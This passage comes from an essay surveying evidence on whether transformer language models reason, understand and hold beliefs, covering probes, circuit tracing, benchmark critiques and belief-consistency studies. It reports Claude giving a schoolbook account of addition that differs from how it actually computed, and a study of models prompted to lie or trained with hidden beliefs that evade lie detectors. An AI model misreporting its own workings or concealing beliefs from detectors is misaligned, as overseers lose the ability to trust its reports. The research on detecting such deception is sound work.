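where $\vec a_t$ is the acceleration that gravity causes. Two positions are therefore enough for Newton's method but give little to fit an ellipse to. The pattern reversed, with 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse. The same kind of transformer can thus come to represent either theory. The Newtonian version was worse at predicting, because small errors affect it more, so training for accuracy alone would have favoured Kepler.

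Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that this test can destroy the knowledge it is meant to measure, because training a model further changes its weights. When they repeated the orbit experiment, the extra training made the deeper layers discard changing quantities like speed and distance and rely on constants like mass. With the original weights, a linear probe recovered the inverse-square law in unfamiliar solar systems with a correlation above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 after further training.

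Both replies rely on probes, which don't show whether the models use the force to predict the next position. Vafa and colleagues can also answer that a law of gravity is worth learning because it helps with new problems, and a model that loses the law as soon as it is trained on a new problem can't use it that way.

### Two circuits in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, whose rhyme experiment found planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, used the same method to trace how the model answers some short questions. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", and with those for British Columbia it answered "Victoria". This is reasoning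 in the stronger sense, although the model also used a stored association that linked Dallas more directly to Austin.

To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the answer at around 92. The other worked out from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit must be 5. Neither is enough alone, but together they give the exact answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5, because only one number that close has the right last digit. Here that number is 95. The part of the model that combines a final 6 with a final 9 was also active in very different texts, for instance when the model was predicting a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

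When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. The model may have learned to describe addition from people's descriptions, while training separately shaped how it adds. The mismatch is a reason to distrust the model's account of its own workings, but not its ability to add.

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, it captured only part of the computation and didn't explain why attention went where it did. The published examples show that a language model can work through an intermediate step without writing it down, but because they are among the successes, they can't establish how often it does so.

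### Is a patchwork of heuristics understanding?

Most of these models contain a mixture of accurate representations, shortcuts and rules that work only in some conditions. One view is that this mixture is a lesser degree of understanding. Understanding in the weaker sense comes in degrees, because a system can handle a wider or narrower range of cases. Heuristics can also work better together than any of them does alone, as the two halves of Claude's addition do. And a system may perform unreliably but still have real knowledge, just as someone who loses count of bus stops may get off in the wrong place and still know the city well. Beckmann and colleagues therefore suggest that researchers ask which parts of a world model's job a system can do, and when, rather than whether it has a world model.

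Kepler is a good example for this side. He had no law of gravity, and his ellipses don't explain why planets move as they do, but it would be odd to say he understood nothing about their motion.

The opposite view is that understanding requires grasping what the cases have in common, which no number of separate rules can amount to. Teoh and colleagues cite Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre. It predicted the sky accurately, yet implied that the Moon was at times twice as close as at others. More corrections would have improved its predictions without bringing it nearer to the truth. Likewise, the orbit model's five formulas are not rough versions of Newton's law, and a formula that ignores distance isn't partly right about gravity. Liu and colleagues argue that a system which only fits curves is tied to the kinds of orbit it has seen. On other kinds, its rules may fail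 with nothing inside the system to indicate that they no longer apply.

The second view is persuasive where the rules really are separate, but that has to be shown for each model. If the rules are separate, correcting one should leave the others unchanged. In the taxi model trained on random routes, strengthening a single signal improved the results of all three of Vafa and colleagues' tests, which makes sense if many decisions rely on one map. In the Othello model, changing one disc on its internal board produced the right set of legal moves, even for boards that could not occur in a real game. These two models have a limited but real understanding of their small worlds in the stronger sense too, because their success comes from an internal structure that matches the subject. The taxi model trained on shortest routes mostly lacks such a structure, although it is also a transformer trained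 to predict the next token.

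## How models do on tests of reasoning and understanding

The Othello and taxi models are small enough for researchers to work out much of what happens inside them. The largest commercial models are too big for that, so most of the evidence about their reasoning comes from their scores on test problems. Critics often treat low scores as evidence about the transformer's design.

A failed test is evidence of a limit in the transformer's design only if the failure persists when developers make the model larger, train it differently or reword the question, because none of these changes the design. The failure should also occur on the problems that the supposed limit would make hard. If the fixed number of layers were to blame, for example, a model would fail at problems with many steps that depend on earlier ones when it had to answer at once, and do much better when it could write out its working.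 A failure that disappears in the next model, or is as common on easy problems as on hard ones, probably has some other cause.

### School problems with new numbers

GSM8K is a popular set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that need only the four basic operations. By 2024 the best models got about 95% of them right, but the problems were public and may have been in the training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra conditions, and a set called NoOp, in which each problem contains a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

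In one NoOp problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is $44+58+88=190$. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The table gives the percentage of problems that five of the 25 models got right.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
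|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models cannot reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data. But the table suggests that the transformer's design does not rule out reasoning. Adding two conditions cut Phi-3-mini's score by more than half but did not lower o1-preview's. The irrelevant remark lowered all five models' scores, with the smallest drop for the strongest model.

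The effect of new numbers is also less certain than it looked. A score of 85 out of 100 has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.85\times0.15/100}$, or about 3.6 percentage points, so Phi-3-mini's drop of 4.3 points could easily be chance. *GSM-Symbolic* concedes in an appendix that the drops are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models with a method that allows for some problems being harder than others, and found that only eight models' scores changed significantly. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which explained the change in about half of those eight. For five of the eight, the effect disappeared under all four of the other prompt formats they tried.

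They did not retest the irrelevant remarks. The closest thing to a retest is *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), which applied seven kinds of change, each at several strengths, to the same 100 problems. When the change added distracting context, only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed. The test did not use the NoOp remarks themselves, but its result makes it hard to attribute this failure to the transformer's design.

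### Towers of disks

Some of the same researchers at Apple then tested models that write out long chains of thought (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*). They used puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of $n$ disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

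Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini could solve puzzles up to a certain size and then failed almost completely. Claude solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks nearly every time but began to fail at eight. Each model wrote shorter chains of thought as the puzzles neared the size at which it failed, although it had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. Claude also made errors at unexpected points. It could make 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, and it failed at a River Crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

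Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet Apple's test counted these cases as failures. Writing out the Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks also takes some 82,000 tokens, at about ten per move, but Claude could write only 64,000. Some models wrote that they were stopping early to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though this was a small trial.

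Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible crossings and the towers with more than 12 disks, and their main finding held. The full list of moves for eight disks needs only about 2,550 tokens, and the first mistake typically came around move 40. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the token limit, and suggests that the models wrongly estimate how many tokens they can use.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time. It still failed at about eight disks, which suggests that the length of the answer isn't the whole problem. Two copies of the model working together did worse and often moved disks back and forth without making progress. But on River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, Gemini could handle 100 pairs with a boat for four. It struggled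 mainly with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of crossings are safe.

So these models did fail, but nothing known about transformers predicts a limit at eight disks. Each move takes little calculation, and the model can write down the position after every move. Shojaee and colleagues themselves suggest that models do so badly at River Crossing because the web contains few examples of its larger versions, which would make the failure a problem of training. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that splits the 20-disk puzzle into small pieces for language models and completes more than a million moves without a mistake. Models can evidently make the individual moves, although this doesn't show that one model could keep track of the whole puzzle unaided.

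Later models show the same pattern. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives GPT-5's results on logic puzzles at four levels of difficulty, with five puzzles per level. On four types of puzzle, Tents, Lightup, Keen and Dominosa, GPT-5 solved every puzzle at the three lower levels and none at the highest. On another type, Galaxies, its answers shrank from about 21,000 tokens at the "easy" level to 5,400 at "hard", much as Apple had observed. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), whose list of models includes GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, also describes sharp collapses. This collapse on harder problems is the best example so far of a failure that persists, but training can greatly change the problem size at which models fail, as it did on the running-total task.

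### Would a person pass?

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence (what someone knows how to do) from performance (what they do on a given occasion). A person who knows how to multiply may still get a long multiplication wrong. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* takes Apple's results as very bad news for language models but admits that many people also fail the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. It replies that people invented computers to do such tedious things. That is a fair complaint about a product, but it doesn't support the argument that models can't reason, because the same standard would imply that many people can't reason either.

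The distinction can also be used to excuse any failure, so a claim of hidden competence needs evidence. One kind of evidence is success after the tester removes an incidental obstacle. Lawsen did this by asking for a program, and the correct programs suggest that the models had the general method. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and that a student in an integration exam doesn't get credit for using software. In their own experiment, models failed even when given the algorithm, which points to a narrower weakness in that the models could not reliably carry out a few hundred simple steps by hand.

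TechRadar's *What Sudoku reveals about the limits of LLMs* draws a much broader conclusion from a different puzzle. Its author is the chief executive of Pathway, which develops a rival to the transformer. The article cites a study in which o3-mini, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 solved none of a set of very hard Sudokus, and argues that transformers can't keep several possibilities open or abandon a dead end without putting every thought into words. But writing out its reasoning is one way a model can abandon a dead end, and the models in the study date from early 2025.

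GPT-5's results include a puzzle called Solo, which is apparently a well-known puzzle collection's name for Sudoku. The model solved all five puzzles at the "trivial" level, all five at "normal" and four of the five at "hard", but none at "easy". Something other than difficulty must have caused the failures at "easy".

### Right definitions, wrong examples

Good performance can also mislead. If a person can explain what a haiku is, we assume they can also recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this assumption works for people because they misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in the definition and in every poem.

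To state this precisely, let an interpretation of a concept be a function $f$ that labels each relevant text as correct or incorrect, and let $f^*$ be the right one. The interpretations that people might have form a limited set $\mathcal F_h$. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ such that

$$f\in\mathcal F_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\text{ for all }x\in S\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f^*.$$

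A good exam uses a set of questions that people can answer all correctly only if they understand the concept. A model that interprets the concept in a way no human would can pass the exam and still misapply the concept elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the same name.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but often failed to use the ones they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the tasks when asked to write an example, and 40% when asked to edit one. They also misclassified about 28% of examples. The paper reports this as a 55% failure rate because it doubles the error rate, so that random guessing would score 100%. In one test, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, filled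 a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly judged that it didn't rhyme.

The models also had to judge their own examples in a separate query. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, o3-mini 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 0.04. So not every transformer is as inconsistent as GPT-4o. But consistency didn't guarantee correct use, since DeepSeek-R1 still got 52% of the editing tasks wrong.

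The claim that no human would make these errors is less secure, because Mancoridis and colleagues support it with examples rather than scores from people who took the same test. Many students can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but can't find one, so defining a concept may be a poor test of understanding it. But when the researchers also required a model to classify several examples correctly before crediting it with understanding, its later answers improved only modestly.

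All these models are now old, but newer ones can fail in a similar way. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro problems set in worlds with altered physics. None passed the whole test in any of 15 trials, although some passed parts of it. Typically, a model correctly stated that a quantity decayed exponentially with time, then used a formula from ordinary physics to calculate it. This may be because training has made the ordinary formula such a strong habit that stating the new rule doesn't override it.

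A model can also be marked wrong because of a mistake in the benchmark. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts rechecked questions that a model kept missing. In a benchmark on condensed matter theory, 30 of the 32 apparent errors were the benchmark's and two were the model's.

### A catalogue of failures

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, reviewed many such studies. They call a failure "fundamental" if it affects many kinds of task and usually comes from the architecture. Their examples include the "reversal curse" and failures at counting and combining facts.

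The evidence suggests that the reversal curse results from how a model is trained, not from the transformer design. Suppose a model learns in training that Anna Berg is the composer of *Night Train* (an invented example). When asked who composed *Night Train*, it may fail to answer correctly. The review attributes this failure to training that predicts text in one direction only. It reports that BERT, also a transformer, does not have the problem. BERT learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. Training on reversed versions of the facts also helps.

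Other failures have several possible causes. For counting errors, Song and colleagues list tokenization, the encoding of positions and the training data in their review. They think human writing and human raters are partly responsible for biases such as anchoring, where early information has too much influence. People have these biases too, so having them doesn't show that a system doesn't reason. Song and colleagues say they are not trying to settle whether models reason as people do.

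In *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has criticised deep learning for over a decade, writes that the researchers found lots of problems "everywhere they looked" and that the review implicitly makes a case for abandoning language models. Marcus discloses that Goodman once worked at his startup. Song was more moderate, telling Live Science that language models are "clearly part of the AGI picture" but that scaling alone probably won't fix every failure. Song's view is closer to what the review supports, because the review gathers failures from models of different ages and can't establish which of them will last.

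Some low scores on reasoning tests don't last long. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, tests models on unfamiliar turn-based games. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory of a game, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't act on it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 later took a wide lead, which ARC Prize attributes to better logical reasoning. Even so, only six of the 25 public games had been solved by then.

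### Open problems and checked proofs

An open problem is a harder test than any of these, because its answer can't have been in the training data. In early 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted a researcher who was astonished that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem the researcher had worked on for weeks. When the answer to such a problem is a proof, it can be checked by a program such as Lean, which accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, but after that the proof's validity doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model. Guessing the result isn't enough, because the model has to supply the steps. Producing a valid proof of something new is reasoning in the weaker sense, at least on that problem, and a single case is enough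 to refute the claim that no language model can do it.

A checked proof reveals much less about how a model found it. If a developer sets 10,000 copies of a model to work on a problem, rare successes can be enough. If each independent attempt has a one in 10,000 chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-10^{-4})^{10{,}000}\approx0.63,$$

and the checker can pick out the one that worked. A proof found in this way therefore doesn't establish how reliable a single attempt is. But blind search would be hopeless, because there are far too many possible sequences of tokens to try. The checker can reject bad proofs, but something has to propose good ones, and in such a system that is the language model.

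A valid proof does not establish that the model that wrote it understands it. A proof can convince readers that a statement is true without helping them see why. One could test whether a model grasps the idea behind its proof by asking it to explain which steps are essential and adapt them to related problems.

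## Whether models have beliefs at all

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, thinks that language models usually don't have beliefs. He finds it hard to settle whether they reason, because logic, unlike belief, doesn't depend on what the sentences are about. In his example, if all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever those words mean.

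### Checking against the world

A person and a simple chatbot might both answer "Burundi" when asked which country lies south of Rwanda. The person could check the answer by looking at a map or asking someone who knows, but the language model inside the chatbot can only supply words that are likely to come next. Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is a likely continuation isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. An encyclopedia also contains that fact but has no beliefs about it.

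Bob can believe this particular fact without checking it. Shanahan's more general condition is that a system has beliefs about the world only if it can revise them in the light of evidence from the world. A bare model, meaning the trained network without surrounding software, can't do this, and in Shanahan's view neither can a simple chatbot.

The argument has less force against today's assistants, which can search the web, run programs and look at images. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan says he never meant that systems built on language models cannot have beliefs, and that the word "belief" becomes more appropriate as developers add such abilities. His standard example of belief is someone who is asked whether a pot is full, goes to look and reports back. A coding agent does something similar when it expects a test to pass, runs it, sees it fail and changes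 its diagnosis. Being able to look at images may not be enough on its own. A model that labels a picture "dog" may be responding to a kennel, because kennels and dogs often appear together.

None of this depends on the transformer's layers. Shanahan's answer could change if the same network were connected to a robot's camera and arms.

The 2022 paper also makes the stronger claim that a bare model's internal mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth or otherwise" of the words it predicts. That doesn't follow from a lack of contact with the world. Someone locked in a library could still work out which books were unreliable by comparing them with the others. Researchers can look inside a model to investigate whether it does anything like this.

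### Plausible or true

Another argument, made in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, is that a language model is trained only to predict tokens, so its implicit beliefs, if it has any, are about which tokens tend to occur together. A person who answers a question about Jackson Heights, by contrast, relies on the belief that this name refers to a neighbourhood in Queens.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Alexander drew the same distinction for prediction in general. Keeping track of the truth could help a model predict text, since people write many true sentences and false ones are more common in some kinds of text than in others. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude only that models might have beliefs, and that experiments are needed to find out.

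The critics are right that training a model to produce plausible text makes its statements poor evidence of its beliefs. A purely pretrained model would repeat a popular mistake about the Great Wall of China even if it represented the claim as false.

### What a belief would have to be

Which experiments are relevant depends on the theory of belief. Under interpretationism, as stated by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025), whom Smolin and Wilder (2026) quote in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) applies a similar idea, from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, to language models. People successfully predict what animals will do by working out what the animals believe, and researchers can try the same with models.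 The paper adds that stricter definitions often exclude beliefs that people hold.

If interpretationism is right, a lack of contact with the world rules out beliefs only if it makes the system's behaviour too hard to predict by attributing beliefs to it. Representational theories also require an internal state that represents something as true and helps produce the behaviour. An impossibly large table that lists a sensible answer to every question would therefore have beliefs on the simplest interpretationist view but not on a representational one. Shanahan takes neither side and asks when it is appropriate to use the ordinary word "belief", which was originally used for living creatures that act and find things out.

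Interpretationists also have to decide how accurate predictions must be, and whether a simpler explanation would do as well. Goldstein and Levinstein reject the objection that memorization and shallow shortcuts fully explain what language models do. That objection would be hard to maintain if a belief inferred from some of a model's answers correctly predicted its answers to quite different questions.

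### Four criteria for a representation of truth

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look for beliefs inside the model. Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, read and change any of the model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling a representation in those activations a belief, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

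One is accuracy, which means that the representation should mostly mark true statements as true on subjects where the model should know the answers. Capital cities are a fair test, unlike free will or Keynesian economics. Accuracy matters because beliefs are supposed to help explain why models perform well, and a representation that was usually wrong wouldn't explain that.

The representation should also be coherent. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and rewording a sentence should make no difference. Researchers can test for coherence even where nobody knows the facts. The number of stars in the Milky Way is either even or odd, so a coherent system can't assign a high probability to both. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply a related standard to behaviour. They judge how robust a belief is partly by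 whether the model also answers questions about neighbouring facts correctly.

Uniformity means that one method of reading the representation works for all subjects, from cities to arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for researchers' benefit. A model that tracked the truth differently for every subject would have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read its beliefs about a new subject.

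Finally, the model has to use the representation. Suppose it is raining and a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it switches from the umbrella to the newspaper, it was using that representation. Without this criterion, researchers using a probe could attribute beliefs to the model that it doesn't have. Someone whose uncle is always wrong about whether share prices will rise can make accurate forecasts by reversing his predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts.

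### Looking for truth in the activations

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find truth through coherence alone. They turned each yes-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and trained a probe to give them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$. The probe never learned which answers were right. Its training reduced the sum

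$$(p^++p^--1)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. One model had already trained on most of them. Across the other five, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy on its activations rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed able to find the right answer in a model that was giving the wrong one.

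In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) then tried the method on LLaMA 30B, a model from Meta, using simple statements and their negations. The probes were almost perfectly coherent, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is the lowest possible score. The probe at the last layer gave an average probability of 0.97 to statements without a negation and 0.04 to negated ones. It had learned to detect the word "not", which is enough to satisfy the formula because each pair contains exactly one negated statement.

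Hiding the negation from the probe more effectively might have prevented this failure, but Levinstein and Herrmann think the problem is more general. The probability that a statement is both true and widely believed, plus the probability that it is not both, also equals one. Coherence therefore can't distinguish truth from many other properties.

Training a probe on labelled statements, as Azaria and Mitchell did, meets the accuracy criterion but has a similar weakness. Levinstein and Herrmann's version correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts but only 37% to 41% of negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", as one would expect if the probe mostly ignored the negation. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

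Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, took more care to separate truth from things that resemble it. They gave Llama 2 models simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, along with negations and combinations using "and" or "or". To find where the models might represent truth, they took a false statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and replaced some of its activations with those from the same sentence about Toronto. Activations at the end of the sentence had a large effect on whether the model labelled the statement true or false. When Marks and Tegmark plotted these activations, true and false statements fell into separate groups. A simple way to find the direction between the groups is to subtract one average from the other:

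$$\theta=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}.$$

Negated statements also helped the researchers distinguish truth from probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, which would make the sentence false. Among negated statements about cities, true ones tended to be less probable (a correlation of −0.63), and the correlation was stronger among negated translations (−0.89). A direction that separates true from false in both ordinary and negated statements therefore can't simply measure how likely the text is. This is evidence against the idea that models can represent only facts about tokens.

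The representation was more uniform in larger models. The smallest, with 7 billion parameters, grouped comparisons of numbers by superficial features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70-billion-parameter model, they separated in the same direction for both. Herrmann and Levinstein still see weak evidence against uniformity, because the direction sometimes differs even between closely related kinds of statement.

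Marks and Tegmark could also make the models treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by changing the activations. This is evidence that the models use the information about truth in those activations, although the task was only to label statements. A belief should also affect decisions, such as whether to take an umbrella.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether internal representations guide a model's answers. Some prompts contained a false claim, such as that according to the BBC the capital of France is New York. They measured how often the model's activations could be decoded as "Paris" and how often as "New York" while it reasoned. In Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, strengthening one of these representations steered the final answer to match it between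 66.7% and 85.4% of the time. The models clearly use these representations, but a model can represent Paris without representing it as true that Paris is the capital. It could also represent New York in order to reject it. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues try to reduce this problem by averaging over all of the model's reasoning.

The earlier truth probes sort statements only into true and false, so they can't show that a model has no view. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) use a probe with a third category, neither, and interpret the three as belief, disbelief and suspended judgement. They tested 12 models on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. They mainly wanted to measure how stable beliefs are, but they also ran a stricter test of coherence than negations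 provide. They measured probabilities for two separate statements and for a sentence of the form "Given $x$, $P$", then calculated how much the probabilities would have to change to be consistent. The probabilities were rarely fully consistent, but the typical change needed was small, with medians of 0.015 to 0.062 depending on the subject. Some of this coherence may come from the probe rather than the model, because the probe learned to classify the "given" sentences from labels based on the same logic.

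A model's beliefs are hardest to detect when it says the opposite of what it believes. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 models prompted to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. Cooney also trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs, which showed up in their chains of thought and affected how they did other tasks. On these models, the detectors that relied on activations or token probabilities did much worse. A detector that judged the written chain of thought had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used the chains to confirm the beliefs. Cooney concludes that no current detector justifies high confidence about what a model believes. This problem with the detectors doesn't mean that the models had no beliefs.

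### One degree of belief behind 16 answers

Smolin and Wilder approach belief through behaviour, as interpretationists recommend. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, judging by age, medical history and other details
- whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, judging by the conversation so far
- whether the first of two groups in a social science experiment had the higher average result, judging by a description of the study

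For each case they asked 16 questions. Three asked how likely the event was, with the answer given as a number, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as one of five ranges. Another asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 described the decision in three ways, with four versions of each. For example, a model might be told to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. It might be offered a bet that won four points if the patient was ill and lost one if not. Or it might be told that missing a case was four times as bad as an unnecessary test. All three descriptions set the same 20% threshold. If $p$ is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when $4p>1-p$, or when $p$ is above 20%.

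If the model has a degree of belief $z$ that the patient is ill, it should be possible to predict all 16 answers from this one number. For the yes-no decisions, Smolin and Wilder use the formula

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{yes to question }j)}{\Pr(\text{no to question }j)}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\ln\frac{z}{1-z}.$$

The more strongly the model believes that the patient is ill, the more likely it is to say yes. $\beta_j$, which must be positive, determines how sharply its answers change from no to yes, and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ together determine the degree of belief at which they change. Suppose that $\beta_j$ is 4 and $z$ is 0.3 (invented numbers). If the answer changes at 20%, the model will say yes about 90% of the time. If it changes at 33.3%, the model will say yes about 35% of the time.

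The values $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ vary only by question, and $z$ varies only by patient. Smolin and Wilder estimated $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ from one set of cases. On new cases, they inferred $z$ from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers.

They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For the most capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower.

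The result could easily have gone against belief, since no single number could have predicted a model's answers about both bets and screening if it had judged them on different bases. Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, but the predictions hardly changed. A large improvement would have suggested that the answers depended on separate, largely unrelated tendencies. More flexible curves didn't improve the predictions either.

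They then predicted decisions in a domain and a format that they hadn't used to fit the formula, and the predictions were still accurate for the best models. For these models, the answer to a direct question about probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models whose decisions they examined more closely, changed its answers near the probabilities that the instructions implied. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to say yes when the same decision was presented as a bet. Their answers still rose and fell with a shared degree of belief, but they didn't turn it into decisions consistently.

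This is good evidence that capable models give coherent answers, that the same pattern holds across subjects, and that their decisions follow their stated probabilities. It does not test accuracy, because a model could be consistently wrong. It also covers only one-off judgements about yes-no facts, and the same model can reach different degrees of belief on different runs of reasoning. A critic can add that an ordinary risk calculator would do perfectly on the kidney cases by calculating a probability from the patient's details and comparing it with the threshold. Interpretationists might say that the calculator has a very narrow kind of belief, and that the models have a wider kind because they did well in three unrelated domains. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the results are evidence of belief.

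The difference between weak and strong models is evidence against the view that the transformer's design rules out belief in the functional sense. As far as is publicly known, all these models are variations on that design and first learned by predicting tokens. If the design made it impossible to have a coherent degree of belief that guides decisions, the strong models should have failed too. Results from the three sizes of Llama 2 also support this conclusion, since only the largest represented the truth of both kinds of number comparison in the same direction. The trend doesn't isolate the cause, because stronger models are usually larger, newer and more heavily post-trained. It also doesn't answer Shanahan's objection, because a bare model can't check its statements against the world, however capable it is.

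## Keeping a choice that is not written down

A person asked to think of a number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret usually picks one and can then answer questions about it. A language model given the same request will also say it has a number in mind. If it does, some internal state should determine its later answers, even though the number appears nowhere in the text.

### Ten questions about one number

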